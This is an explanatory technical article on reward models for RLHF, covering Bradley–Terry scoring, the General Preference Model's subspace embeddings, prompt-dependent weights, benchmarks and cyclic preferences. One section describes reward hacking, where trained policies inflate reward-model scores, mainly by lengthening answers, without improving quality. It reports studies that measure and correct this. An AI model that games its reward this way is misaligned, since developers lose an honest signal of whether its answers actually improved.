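# Multi-attribute preference signals from reward models split into subspaces

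## What is a reward model, and why want more than one number from it?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt, in place of human judges, when developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, and people cannot read every answer the language model produces during training. So people judge a sample of answers, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

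The score is usually a single number. Several lines of research try to get more than one score from the same model, such as one that tracks accuracy and another that tracks style.

### From comparisons to a score

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge found better. Usually, people read a prompt with two responses and pick one, sometimes marking how strongly they prefer it, and each judgement becomes a trio of prompt, chosen response and rejected response (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) says the judge can also be another model or a simple rule, such as preferring the forum answer with more upvotes. Comparisons became popular because people give them more easily than numerical grades, but they are noisy. On some older test sets, annotators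 disagree so often that no reward model can exceed 60 to 70% accuracy.

To build a reward model, developers typically copy a language model and swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to the comparisons. Each response has one score, and the difference of two scores gives the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

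P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case. With 100 judges, 80 of whom prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the difference equals log(80/20), about 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. A score of 2 has no meaning by itself, since the formula contains only the difference between the scores and adding 10 to both would change nothing.

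Training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss is an old method, but it is hard to beat. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 27-billion-parameter model with eight losses. The plain Bradley–Terry loss scored highest on the RewardBench test, with 93.8 points, though six of the seven alternatives came within 1.5 points of it. The case for several scores does not depend on a single score failing to predict ordinary comparisons.

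### What one score leaves out

Take the question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" and three possible answers. One says "1989" and stops. Another is a graceful paragraph on the end of the Cold War that gives the year as 1991. The last is a clumsy sentence that places the event "around 1990". Imagine a reward model that, in effect, adds up accuracy and fluency:

| Answer | Accuracy | Fluency | Score |
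|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and curt | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Fluent and wrong | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Middling on both | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

All three answers get 2.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives every pairing a probability of one half, as it would for two copies of the same text. Separate scores would show that the accurate answer is 1.5 points higher on accuracy and 1.5 points lower on fluency than the fluent but wrong one. The tie also breaks easily. If the policy learns to raise the wrong answer's fluency from 2.0 to 2.6, the wrong answer beats the right one with a probability of 65%.

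Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* for a vector of scores, because one number cannot show how a response trades helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and style against each other. Training on one number amplifies whichever quality the reward model is most sensitive to and lets the others decline.

The separate scores must eventually be combined, because a training algorithm has to make a response either more or less likely. Umer and colleagues combine them with a weighted sum. Any benefit of using a vector comes before that sum, when a developer can put the scores on a common scale, monitor them separately and change their weights. Separate scores are also hard to get from comparisons, because a judge who picks the curt answer doesn't record why. Developers must either collect labels for each quality or infer the qualities from patterns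 across many pairs.

### Reward hacking, with length as the example

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the effect takes many labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against other reward models trained on its labels. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and then falls.

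The best-known way to get a higher score from a reward model is to write a longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among those chosen in preference datasets, so a reward model can predict judgements better by giving longer responses higher scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

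Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent progress length can explain. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets and compared responses of similar length before and after training, in bins of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Within a bin, a higher score must come from something other than length. On a set of long answers to general questions, 2% of the gain in reward remained within the bins, compared with 27% on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the learned reward model with a reward for coming close to a longer target length. On the general questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% with the learned reward model; on the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these matchups and may favour long answers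 themselves, which weakens the win rates as a measure of quality but does not affect the binned results.

Newer reward models still have this problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, against Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the strongest open reward models. On the chat test Arena-Hard-Auto, its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but its average answer doubled in length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on Arena-Hard-Auto, but its score on another test, AlpacaEval, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Qwen3-8B didn't need the extra length to improve. When Li and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, it scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. Subtracting a length penalty instead worked much worse in their experiments on reasoning tasks, because the policy could then earn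 reward for short answers regardless of quality.

Correcting for length can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. An older model favoured the wordy text. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, showed the opposite bias and more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Longer responses are also sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two common remedies for length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. It also warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to another. A separate score for length would let a developer see when it rises and reduce its weight,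 but would not by itself prevent other shortcuts.

### Three meanings of "decomposition"

Papers on training with several objectives use the word decomposition for operations on quite different objects.

Some researchers split a reward model's output into separate scores for attributes, which are qualities that people can name and judge, such as factual accuracy, safety or brevity. Each score comes from an attribute head, an output trained on labels for that attribute, so the labels determine what the score means.

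Other approaches split the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for a response before scoring it. A subspace is a subset of the directions in that representation, with its own score. The central example is the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector and compares two vectors within several two-dimensional subspaces. The subspaces aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

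The remaining sense concerns the policy. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthAlign*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, split the changes that training makes to the policy's parameters. Suppose a first round of training has made the policy safer. Lin and colleagues factor the resulting change in a weight matrix into directions, ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition). The strongest directions carry most of what the safety training achieved, and the weak ones hardly affect it. When they next train for helpfulness, they project each update onto the weak directions:

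ΔW_new = P · ∇L_new, with P = Û Ûᵀ

Here ∇L_new is the update that training on the helpfulness data alone would give, and the columns of Û are the weak directions. The method includes as many of these directions as it can without shifting the safety reward by more than a fixed tolerance in a trial where those directions have grown strong. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.96% over the best competing method when they train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together.

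OrthAlign differs from the other two techniques, though all three refer to orthogonal subspaces. It uses separate preference data for each objective and keeps the objectives from overwriting each other in the policy. It does not make a reward model return more than one number, whereas the multi-attribute preference signals discussed here come from splitting a reward model's output or representation.

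### The datasets and tests

Skywork-Reward, one of two datasets that recur in this research, contains 81,973 pairs that Liu and colleagues assembled from public sources. People judged only 13,930 of them. GPT-4 judged 8,504, and ArmoRM, itself a reward model, ranked the other 59,539, about half of which are mathematics problems. Some parts of the dataset target particular qualities. In one, the rejected responses look well-formed but contain errors. Another pairs refusals with compliant answers, and the refusal is labeled as preferred only when the prompt is harmful. Umer and colleagues trained their reward models on this dataset.

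They then trained the policy on prompts from *UltraFeedback*. To build that dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They also tested whether the separate ratings improved a reward model. One trained on the average of the four ratings agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time across four test sets, against 69.9% for one trained on a single overall rating. This small gap could come from the separate ratings themselves or from how they were collected. GPT-4 saw all four responses side by side when it gave the separate ratings, but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating.

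RewardBench tests the reward model directly. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A model gets a prompt right when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing would get 50%. Liu and colleagues learned that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with RewardBench, and released a cleaned version. The larger of their two models scored 94.3 after retraining on the cleaned data, up from 93.8.

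*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model does well there by scoring the right answers close together and well above the wrong ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the old test, and the best score in the paper was 84.1, by a version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

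A good score on such a test does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that the policy can perform much worse when the reward model is built on a different base model from the policy.

AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore evaluates the trained policy. The policy and GPT-4 Turbo answer the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo, also acting as the judge, estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the policy's win rate. The judge is biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for this,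 they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from three terms, for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With this length-controlled win rate, the same two prompts give 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate still varies somewhat with length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), it ranged from 23% to 29% for one model when only the length requested in the prompt changed.

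## How can one preference model be split into subspaces?

The General Preference Model learns from the same preference data as a Bradley–Terry reward model, but it gives each response a vector, called the preference embedding, instead of a score (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*). It compares two responses with a product of their vectors instead of the subtraction r(A) − r(B). That product is a sum of terms, each computed from its own pair of coordinates, and each pair is a subspace.

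### From a response to an embedding

The General Preference Model starts as an ordinary language model. It processes the prompt x followed by the response y, and at the last token it produces a hidden state h, a list of a few thousand numbers. An embedding head then turns h into 2k outputs, where k is the number of subspaces, whereas an ordinary reward model has a single output. In the code for *GPM Gemma 2B* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a small trained version of the model, this head is a single matrix W, so each coordinate of the embedding is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Zhang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 coordinates, or one to four subspaces.

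The model then divides the vector by its own length:

v = W h / ‖W h‖, so that v₁² + v₂² + … + v₂ₖ² = 1

Zhang and colleagues scale each response's vector to unit length to keep training stable and the scores bounded. Otherwise the model could lower its loss on pairs it already ranks correctly by making the vectors longer. Unit length also makes the subspaces depend on each other, because the squares of all the coordinates add up to 1. If a response's two coordinates in one subspace account for 0.64 of that total, only 0.36 is left for all the others.

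### Why swapping the responses must flip the sign

If A beats B with a probability of 70%, B must beat A with a probability of 30%. The model computes the probability as σ(s), where s(A, B) is the score of the comparison. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two probabilities add up to 1 only if

s(A, B) = −s(B, A)

It follows that a response compared with itself scores zero, which gives a probability of one half. Bradley–Terry meets this condition automatically, because r(A) − r(B) changes sign when A and B trade places. A product of vectors needs more care. In general it has the form

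s(A, B) = v_Aᵀ M v_B

which multiplies every coordinate of A by every coordinate of B, multiplies each of these products by an entry of the matrix M, and adds up the results. For the sign to flip whatever the vectors, the entry for "coordinate 1 of A times coordinate 2 of B" must be the negative of the entry for "coordinate 2 of A times coordinate 1 of B", and likewise for every other pair of coordinates. The entries on the diagonal must be zero. A matrix with these properties is skew-symmetric.

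This condition is why the coordinates come in pairs. With a single coordinate per response, the only available product is v_A · v_B, which is the same in either order, so its coefficient must be zero and the model could not prefer anything. Two coordinates allow one useful expression, the difference between the two cross-products. A third coordinate adds nothing by itself. For a skew-symmetric matrix with n rows,

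det(M) = det(Mᵀ) = det(−M) = (−1)ⁿ det(M)

so the determinant is zero whenever n is odd. At least one direction in the space then has no effect on any comparison.

Strictly speaking, the sign flip alone permits an odd number of dimensions but wastes at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues rule out the waste with a second requirement, that the matrix, which they call the preference operator R, must not change the length of a vector. The two requirements together give R² = −I, meaning that applying the operator twice reverses every vector. Its eigenvalues can then only be i and −i. Because R is a real matrix, these occur in equal numbers, and the number of dimensions must be even. Zhang and colleagues prove that every such operator is the same, up to a rotation of the coordinates, as a matrix with identical 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two subspaces, the operator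 swaps the coordinates within each pair and reverses the sign of one of them:

R (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) = (−v₂, v₁, −v₄, v₃)

Each block rotates its own plane by 90 degrees. The operator has no learnable parameters, but fixing it this way loses no generality because the embedding head can learn whatever rotation is needed.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong et al., 2026) studies a closely related model, in which the features of each response are given and the skew-symmetric matrix between them is unknown. The features can have any number of dimensions, but the rank of the matrix, which counts the independent directions that affect the score, is always even, and the paper uses 2r for its upper limit. Without the normalisation, the General Preference Model fits this description exactly. Substituting v = W h turns the score into h_Aᵀ (Wᵀ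 R W) h_B, so the matrix Wᵀ R W acts directly on the hidden states and has a rank of at most 2k.

### The subspace scores and a worked example

The zeros outside the blocks keep the subspaces apart. Coordinates 1 and 2 of one response meet only coordinates 1 and 2 of the other, coordinates 3 and 4 meet only 3 and 4, and so on. For subspace l, the subspace score is

s_l(A, B) = A₂ₗ B₂ₗ₋₁ − A₂ₗ₋₁ B₂ₗ

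where A₂ₗ is the coordinate of A numbered 2l. Geometrically, as Umer and colleagues point out, this is the signed area of the parallelogram that the two responses span in that plane. The model multiplies each subspace score by a subspace weight λ_l, which is never negative and depends on the prompt, and adds the results:

s(A, B) = λ₁ s₁(A, B) + λ₂ s₂(A, B) + … + λₖ sₖ(A, B)

For example, with two subspaces, two responses could have the embeddings A = (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). Both have length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

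| | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of A | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) | |
| Coordinates of B | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6) | |
| Subspace score | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0 × 0 = 0.64 | 0 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36 | |
| With weights 1 and 1 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| With weights 0.5 and 2 | 0.32 | −0.72 | −0.40 |

A is ahead in subspace 1 and B in subspace 2. With equal weights, the sum is positive and A wins. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 2, the sum is negative and B wins, although the embeddings are the same. B wins when λ₂ is more than about 1.78 times λ₁, the ratio of 0.64 to 0.36. If subspace 1 happened to follow accuracy and subspace 2 style, the equal weights might suit a history question and the unequal weights might suit a request for a wedding toast. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that a subspace will follow any quality people can name.

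Because the embeddings have unit length, the absolute values of the subspace scores add up to at most 1. A and B reach that limit (0.64 + 0.36 = 1), so any two responses that differ more than A and B in subspace 1 must differ less in subspace 2.

The sign of the formula is a convention, and Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about it. Their definition of the score applies the operator to A's vector, but their implementation formula applies it to B's, which gives the opposite sign. The table follows the implementation formula, as do Umer and colleagues. The code for *GPM Gemma 2B* follows the definition and would give −0.28 for the equal weights. Either convention works if the same one is used for training and use, because training under the other would produce mirrored embeddings. A developer who combined embeddings trained under one convention with the formula from the other would reverse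 every preference.

### The same comparison as a difference of two phases

A pair of coordinates can also be written as one complex number. For subspace l, let

z_l = v₂ₗ₋₁ + i v₂ₗ

This describes a point in a plane by its distance ρ from the origin and its angle θ, known as the phase. The subspace score becomes

s_l(A, B) = Im(z_l(A) · z̄_l(B)) = ρ_A ρ_B sin(θ_A − θ_B)

where Im takes the imaginary part and the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part of B's number. In subspace 1 of the example, A lies at 90 degrees and B at 0 degrees, both at a distance of 0.8. The sine of 90 degrees is 1, so the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In subspace 2 the angles are the other way round, the distances are 0.6, and the score is −0.36.

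Because of the sine, being further ahead in a subspace is not always better. A response that is 90 degrees ahead of another wins by the largest possible margin. At 120 degrees the margin falls to 87% of that, at 180 degrees the two responses tie, and beyond 180 degrees the one that was ahead loses. Because the phases run in a circle, the model can represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

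A response's distance from the origin of a subspace also matters. A response near the origin ties with nearly every other response in that subspace, so the model can treat a quality as irrelevant to a particular response by placing that response near the origin.

Each subspace also scores responses only in pairs. The phase of response A matters only relative to the phase of response B, so rotating every response in a plane by the same angle leaves all the scores unchanged. To get one number per response in each subspace, a training algorithm has to compare each response with a group of others and average the results.

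### How the model relates to Bradley–Terry

One subspace is enough to reproduce the Bradley–Terry model if the embeddings can have any length. Give every response the coordinates (c, r), where c is a positive constant and r is the response's ordinary reward. The subspace score is then

s(A, B) = r(A) · c − c · r(B) = c (r(A) − r(B))

Zhang and colleagues use this construction, with the coordinates ordered to fit their definition, to show that Bradley–Terry is a special case of their model. If the embeddings have unit length, a single subspace no longer matches Bradley–Terry exactly, because every embedding lies on a circle and the score is the sine of the phase difference rather than the difference itself. The sine is close to the difference when all the responses lie within a narrow arc. For example, the sine of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) is 0.296.

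Adding a second subspace makes the match exact again. The embedding (c, r, √(1 − c² − r²), 0) has length 1, and subspace 2 contributes nothing because the last coordinate of every response is zero. The construction works only if r² is at most 1 − c², so the rewards must fit within a fixed range. Representing an ordinary ranking therefore uses embedding capacity that the model could otherwise use for something else.

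Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, remove this competition by giving the ranking an output of its own. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model has a scalar head beside the embedding head, and its score is

s(A, B) = C₁ (r(A) − r(B)) + C₂ · (sum of the weighted subspace scores)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the developer sets. They clip the reward r to a fixed range to keep training stable. The scalar head adds one output to the 2k that the embedding already has. They argue that a model built only from rotations cannot guarantee a place for a response that beats every member of a cycle, whereas a large enough r can always provide one.

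### How the prompt sets the weights

Zhang and colleagues' eigenvalue scale gate computes the subspace weights, λ₁ to λₖ, from the prompt alone. The weights are the same whichever response comes first, so swapping A and B still flips the sign of every term. If the weights depended only on the first response, the two orders could give margins that differ in size or even have the same sign, and the probabilities would not add up to 1.

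The name comes from a result in linear algebra. Take 2k responses to one prompt and write the score of every pairing in a square table P. Because s(A, B) = −s(B, A), the table is skew-symmetric, and any such table can be factored as

P = U Λ Uᵀ

Here Λ has k blocks along its diagonal, each of them one of the 90-degree blocks above multiplied by a number λ_l, and the eigenvalues of P are iλ_l and −iλ_l. U is an orthogonal matrix with one row for each response. Every row has length 1, as every embedding does. In this factoring the rows of U play the part of the embeddings and the numbers λ_l play the part of the weights. Zhang and colleagues build the model to match:

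s(A, B) = v_Aᵀ D R D v_B

D is a diagonal matrix that contains √λ_l twice for each subspace. Because D appears on both sides of R, each subspace score is multiplied by λ_l. Huang and colleagues put λ_l itself into D, so their subspace scores are multiplied by λ_l².

The factoring motivates this design but does not prove that a trained model will learn the right weights. It applies to a complete table for a fixed set of 2k responses. A trained model with six coordinates has to compare any number of new responses, and its gate must set the weights without using the responses.

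In the code for *GPM Gemma 2B*, the gate is another linear layer, with k outputs, applied to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The model computes each hidden state only from the tokens up to that point, so this hidden state is the same for every response to the prompt. The same forward pass produces both the embedding and the weights.

The code then applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues require only that the weights are not negative. With the softmax, the weights 1 and 1 in the example become 0.5 and 0.5, and the weights 0.5 and 2 become 0.2 and 0.8. The sums become 0.14 and −0.16, so the winners stay the same and the margins shrink. The gate can still move importance from one subspace to another, but it cannot raise all the weights together for a prompt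 on which judges tend to agree strongly.

### The training loss

The model learns the embeddings and the weights together, from the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(s(chosen, rejected) / τ)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with r(chosen) − r(rejected) replaced by the new score divided by a temperature τ (written β in the paper and τ in the conference slides). Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.1 after trying several values on held-out data. A small τ is useful because the score stays between −1 and 1 when the weights add up to 1, and dividing by 0.1 widens that range to between −10 and 10.

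The full cross-entropy loss also accepts a share of judges instead of a single choice. If a proportion p of them prefer A, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(s(A, B) / τ) − (1 − p) log σ(−s(A, B) / τ)

Zhang and colleagues also give a version for data with graded scores, which penalises the squared difference between s/τ and the recorded score.

In the worked example, where every weight is 1, dividing the score of 0.28 by the temperature gives 2.8. The loss is 0.06 if the judge chose A and 2.86 if the judge chose B.

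Suppose that the judge did choose B. The loss depends only on the weighted sum, so the record contains no information about which subspace was at fault. Differentiating the loss shows how training distributes the correction:

- Each subspace score changes in proportion to λ_l · (1 − σ(s(chosen, rejected) / τ)). The factor in brackets is the same for all subspaces, so a subspace with four times the weight receives four times the correction.
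- Each weight changes in proportion to s_l(chosen, rejected) times the same factor. B is ahead in subspace 2 and behind in subspace 1, so training raises λ₂ and lowers λ₁ for prompts like this one.

Over many pairs, the gate comes to give more weight to the subspaces whose scores agree with the judges on a given kind of prompt. But the loss does not require the subspaces to differ. Two subspaces that began with identical coordinates and weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. In practice, the random starting values of the embedding head and the gate prevent this, and the patterns in the data determine how different the subspaces become.

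For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on the cleaned Skywork-Reward data for two passes, in batches of 32 pairs, and cut off inputs at 2,048 tokens. They built one set of models on Gemma-2B-it and another on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Do the gate and the unit length help?

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the gate, without the normalisation and without either. These are their average scores on RewardBench:

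| Base model | Coordinates | Gate and unit length | Gate only | Unit length only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 2 | 80.33 | 81.80 | 80.39 | 80.98 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 4 | 80.43 | 81.33 | 80.46 | 81.06 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6 | 82.29 | 81.33 | 81.05 | 80.81 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 8 | 81.00 | 82.05 | 80.18 | 81.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 91.37 | 90.74 | 91.08 | 91.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 91.60 | 90.18 | 91.17 | 91.56 |
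| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6 | 91.86 | 90.29 | 90.68 | 90.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 91.90 | 90.77 | 90.59 | 90.39 |

Zhang and colleagues write that normalisation consistently improves the models that have a gate. In their results, this holds for the larger base model, where normalisation adds 0.6 to 1.6 points at every size, but for the smaller one it lowers the score at three of the four sizes. They suggest that small models without normalisation or a gate may benefit from the extra freedom.

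The rows with two coordinates give a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance. These rows have only one subspace, so a softmax gate always outputs a weight of 1. If the experiment used the gate in the released code, the models with and without it should be equivalent here, yet their scores differ by up to 0.8 points. With unit length and at least four coordinates, adding the gate changes the score by between −0.03 and +1.31 points, and it helps in five of six cases. This is modest evidence in favour of prompt-dependent weights. Part of the gain could come from a change of scale, because without the gate the weights add up to k instead of 1.

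### What a comparison costs

Running the language model takes by far the most compute, and both a Bradley–Terry reward model and the General Preference Model need one pass per response. Comparing two responses then takes a single subtraction with the Bradley–Terry model. With the General Preference Model, comparing their embeddings takes two multiplications and a subtraction in each subspace, plus the weighting, or nine multiplications in total for three subspaces.

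Pair preference models work differently. PairRM, a well-known example from 2023, takes the prompt and both responses as one text, with separators between them, and a classification head predicts the winner. Every pair needs its own pass through the model:

| Responses to one prompt | Passes, General Preference Model | Passes, pair model | Passes, pair model in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
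| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Umer and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt when they train a policy, so a pair model would need at least three and a half times as many passes per step as a model that embeds each response separately, and each pass would cover a longer text. Zhang and colleagues describe their model's compute as linear in the number of responses because they count passes. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of responses, but the arithmetic for each pair is negligible. Because the score is a sum of products, comparing a response with the average of a group's embeddings gives its average score against the whole group without scoring each pair.

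The last column of the table matters because the design of pair models does not guarantee that they satisfy the sign rule. A language model processes text from left to right, so its prediction can depend on which response comes first. Developers shuffle the order in training data to reduce this effect, but Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Running the model on both orders and averaging the results would restore the symmetry but take twice the compute.

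A pair model has the advantage that it can compare the two texts directly. For example, it can check one answer's calculation against the other's to find the line where they differ. The General Preference Model computes each response's embedding without access to the other response, so everything relevant to any future comparison has to fit into 2k numbers. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between theories that assume features for each pair and theories that assume features for each response. They choose features for each response because they think those are what developers have in practice.

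## What can several subspaces express that one score cannot?

Suppose that a judge compares three answers to the same question and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score r can represent this cycle, because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C). Zhang and colleagues prove that the General Preference Model, with enough subspaces and embeddings of any length, can reproduce every table of pairwise scores in which swapping two responses flips the sign, including cycles like this one.

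### What a single score does with a cycle

In the Bradley–Terry model, the three differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the average loss is lowest when all three differences are zero, which gives each response in a pair a one-half probability of being preferred. If the scores differ, they rank the responses and get at most two of the three pairs right.

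A single subspace of the General Preference Model can represent the whole cycle. If A, B and C are at 240, 120 and 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, each response is 120 degrees ahead of the one it should beat, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.87. With a weight of 1 and the usual temperature of 0.1, each response wins that comparison with a probability above 99.9%.

A cycle can also appear in preference data when no individual judge has cyclic preferences. Imagine three judges who each rank the answers consistently:

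| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three judges can rank answers A, B and C so that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle in the majority's preferences is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a single reward can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no such cycle. A preference model with subspaces could reproduce the majority's choices, but it would represent a disagreement between people as if it were a property of the answers, because its weights depend on the prompt and not on the judge.

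### The test on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four small datasets, of 216 to 363 instances each, which they built from the UltraFeedback ratings. They looked for three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from one pair to the next. For example, A might have a higher rating than B for honesty, B a higher rating than C for truthfulness, and C a higher rating than A for helpfulness. They then trained a Bradley–Terry model and a General Preference Model on the resulting pairs, both starting from Gemma-2B-it:

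| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction-following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues write that a Bradley–Terry model performs like random guessing on cyclic preferences. But three of its four accuracies are closer to two-thirds, the most a single score can reach on a cycle of three, than to one-half.

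The test shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, not that they are common. The ratings for any one criterion are numbers, so they rank the responses and cannot form a cycle; the cycles exist only because Zhang and colleagues switched criteria. They also trained the models for 50 passes over the data and measured accuracy on pairs from the same dataset, though they say these differed from the training pairs.

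The paper also gives two examples from UltraFeedback that it describes as preference cycles under unchanged criteria, but each link depends on what "some evaluators" might prefer, not on recorded choices. One example has three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi. Averaging the four ratings listed for each answer gives 3.5 for A, 3.25 for B and 4.25 for C, which ranks them C, A, B with no cycle.

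### How often are real judgements cyclic?

Papers on this subject often cite older research on choice in general to support the claim that human preferences are cyclic. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1969 psychology paper by Amos Tversky, and Umer and colleagues cite Peter Fishburn's work on decision theory from 1982 and 1991. This research makes cyclic judgements of text plausible, but it cannot show how common such judgements are among people who compare chatbot answers.

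The evidence about language models, which now supply many of the judgements in preference data, is more direct. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on four tasks, including picking the funnier of two jokes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

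In any model with a single score and independent noise, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. (Bradley–Terry would predict 94%.) All seven models tested violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the order and the prompt stayed the same. On the jokes, the win rates fell short of the required level by an average of about 1 to 6 percentage points more than noise would produce.

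Only some of these violations are cycles. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the condition would fail, but A would still be the favourite. In one cycle, from a task about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent rankings, like the three judges above. On the jokes, they found more than one ranking in five of the seven models. They found effectively one in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.6 35B, but these two models also violated the condition, so a mixture does not explain every violation.

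Training data can hide or exclude cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive, but its data pipeline treats cycles as inconsistencies and corrects or down-weights the labels that conflict with a trusted reward model. ArmoRM ranked about 73% of the pairs in the original Skywork-Reward data. It combines its ratings into one score per response, so its rankings contain no cycles for the General Preference Model to learn.

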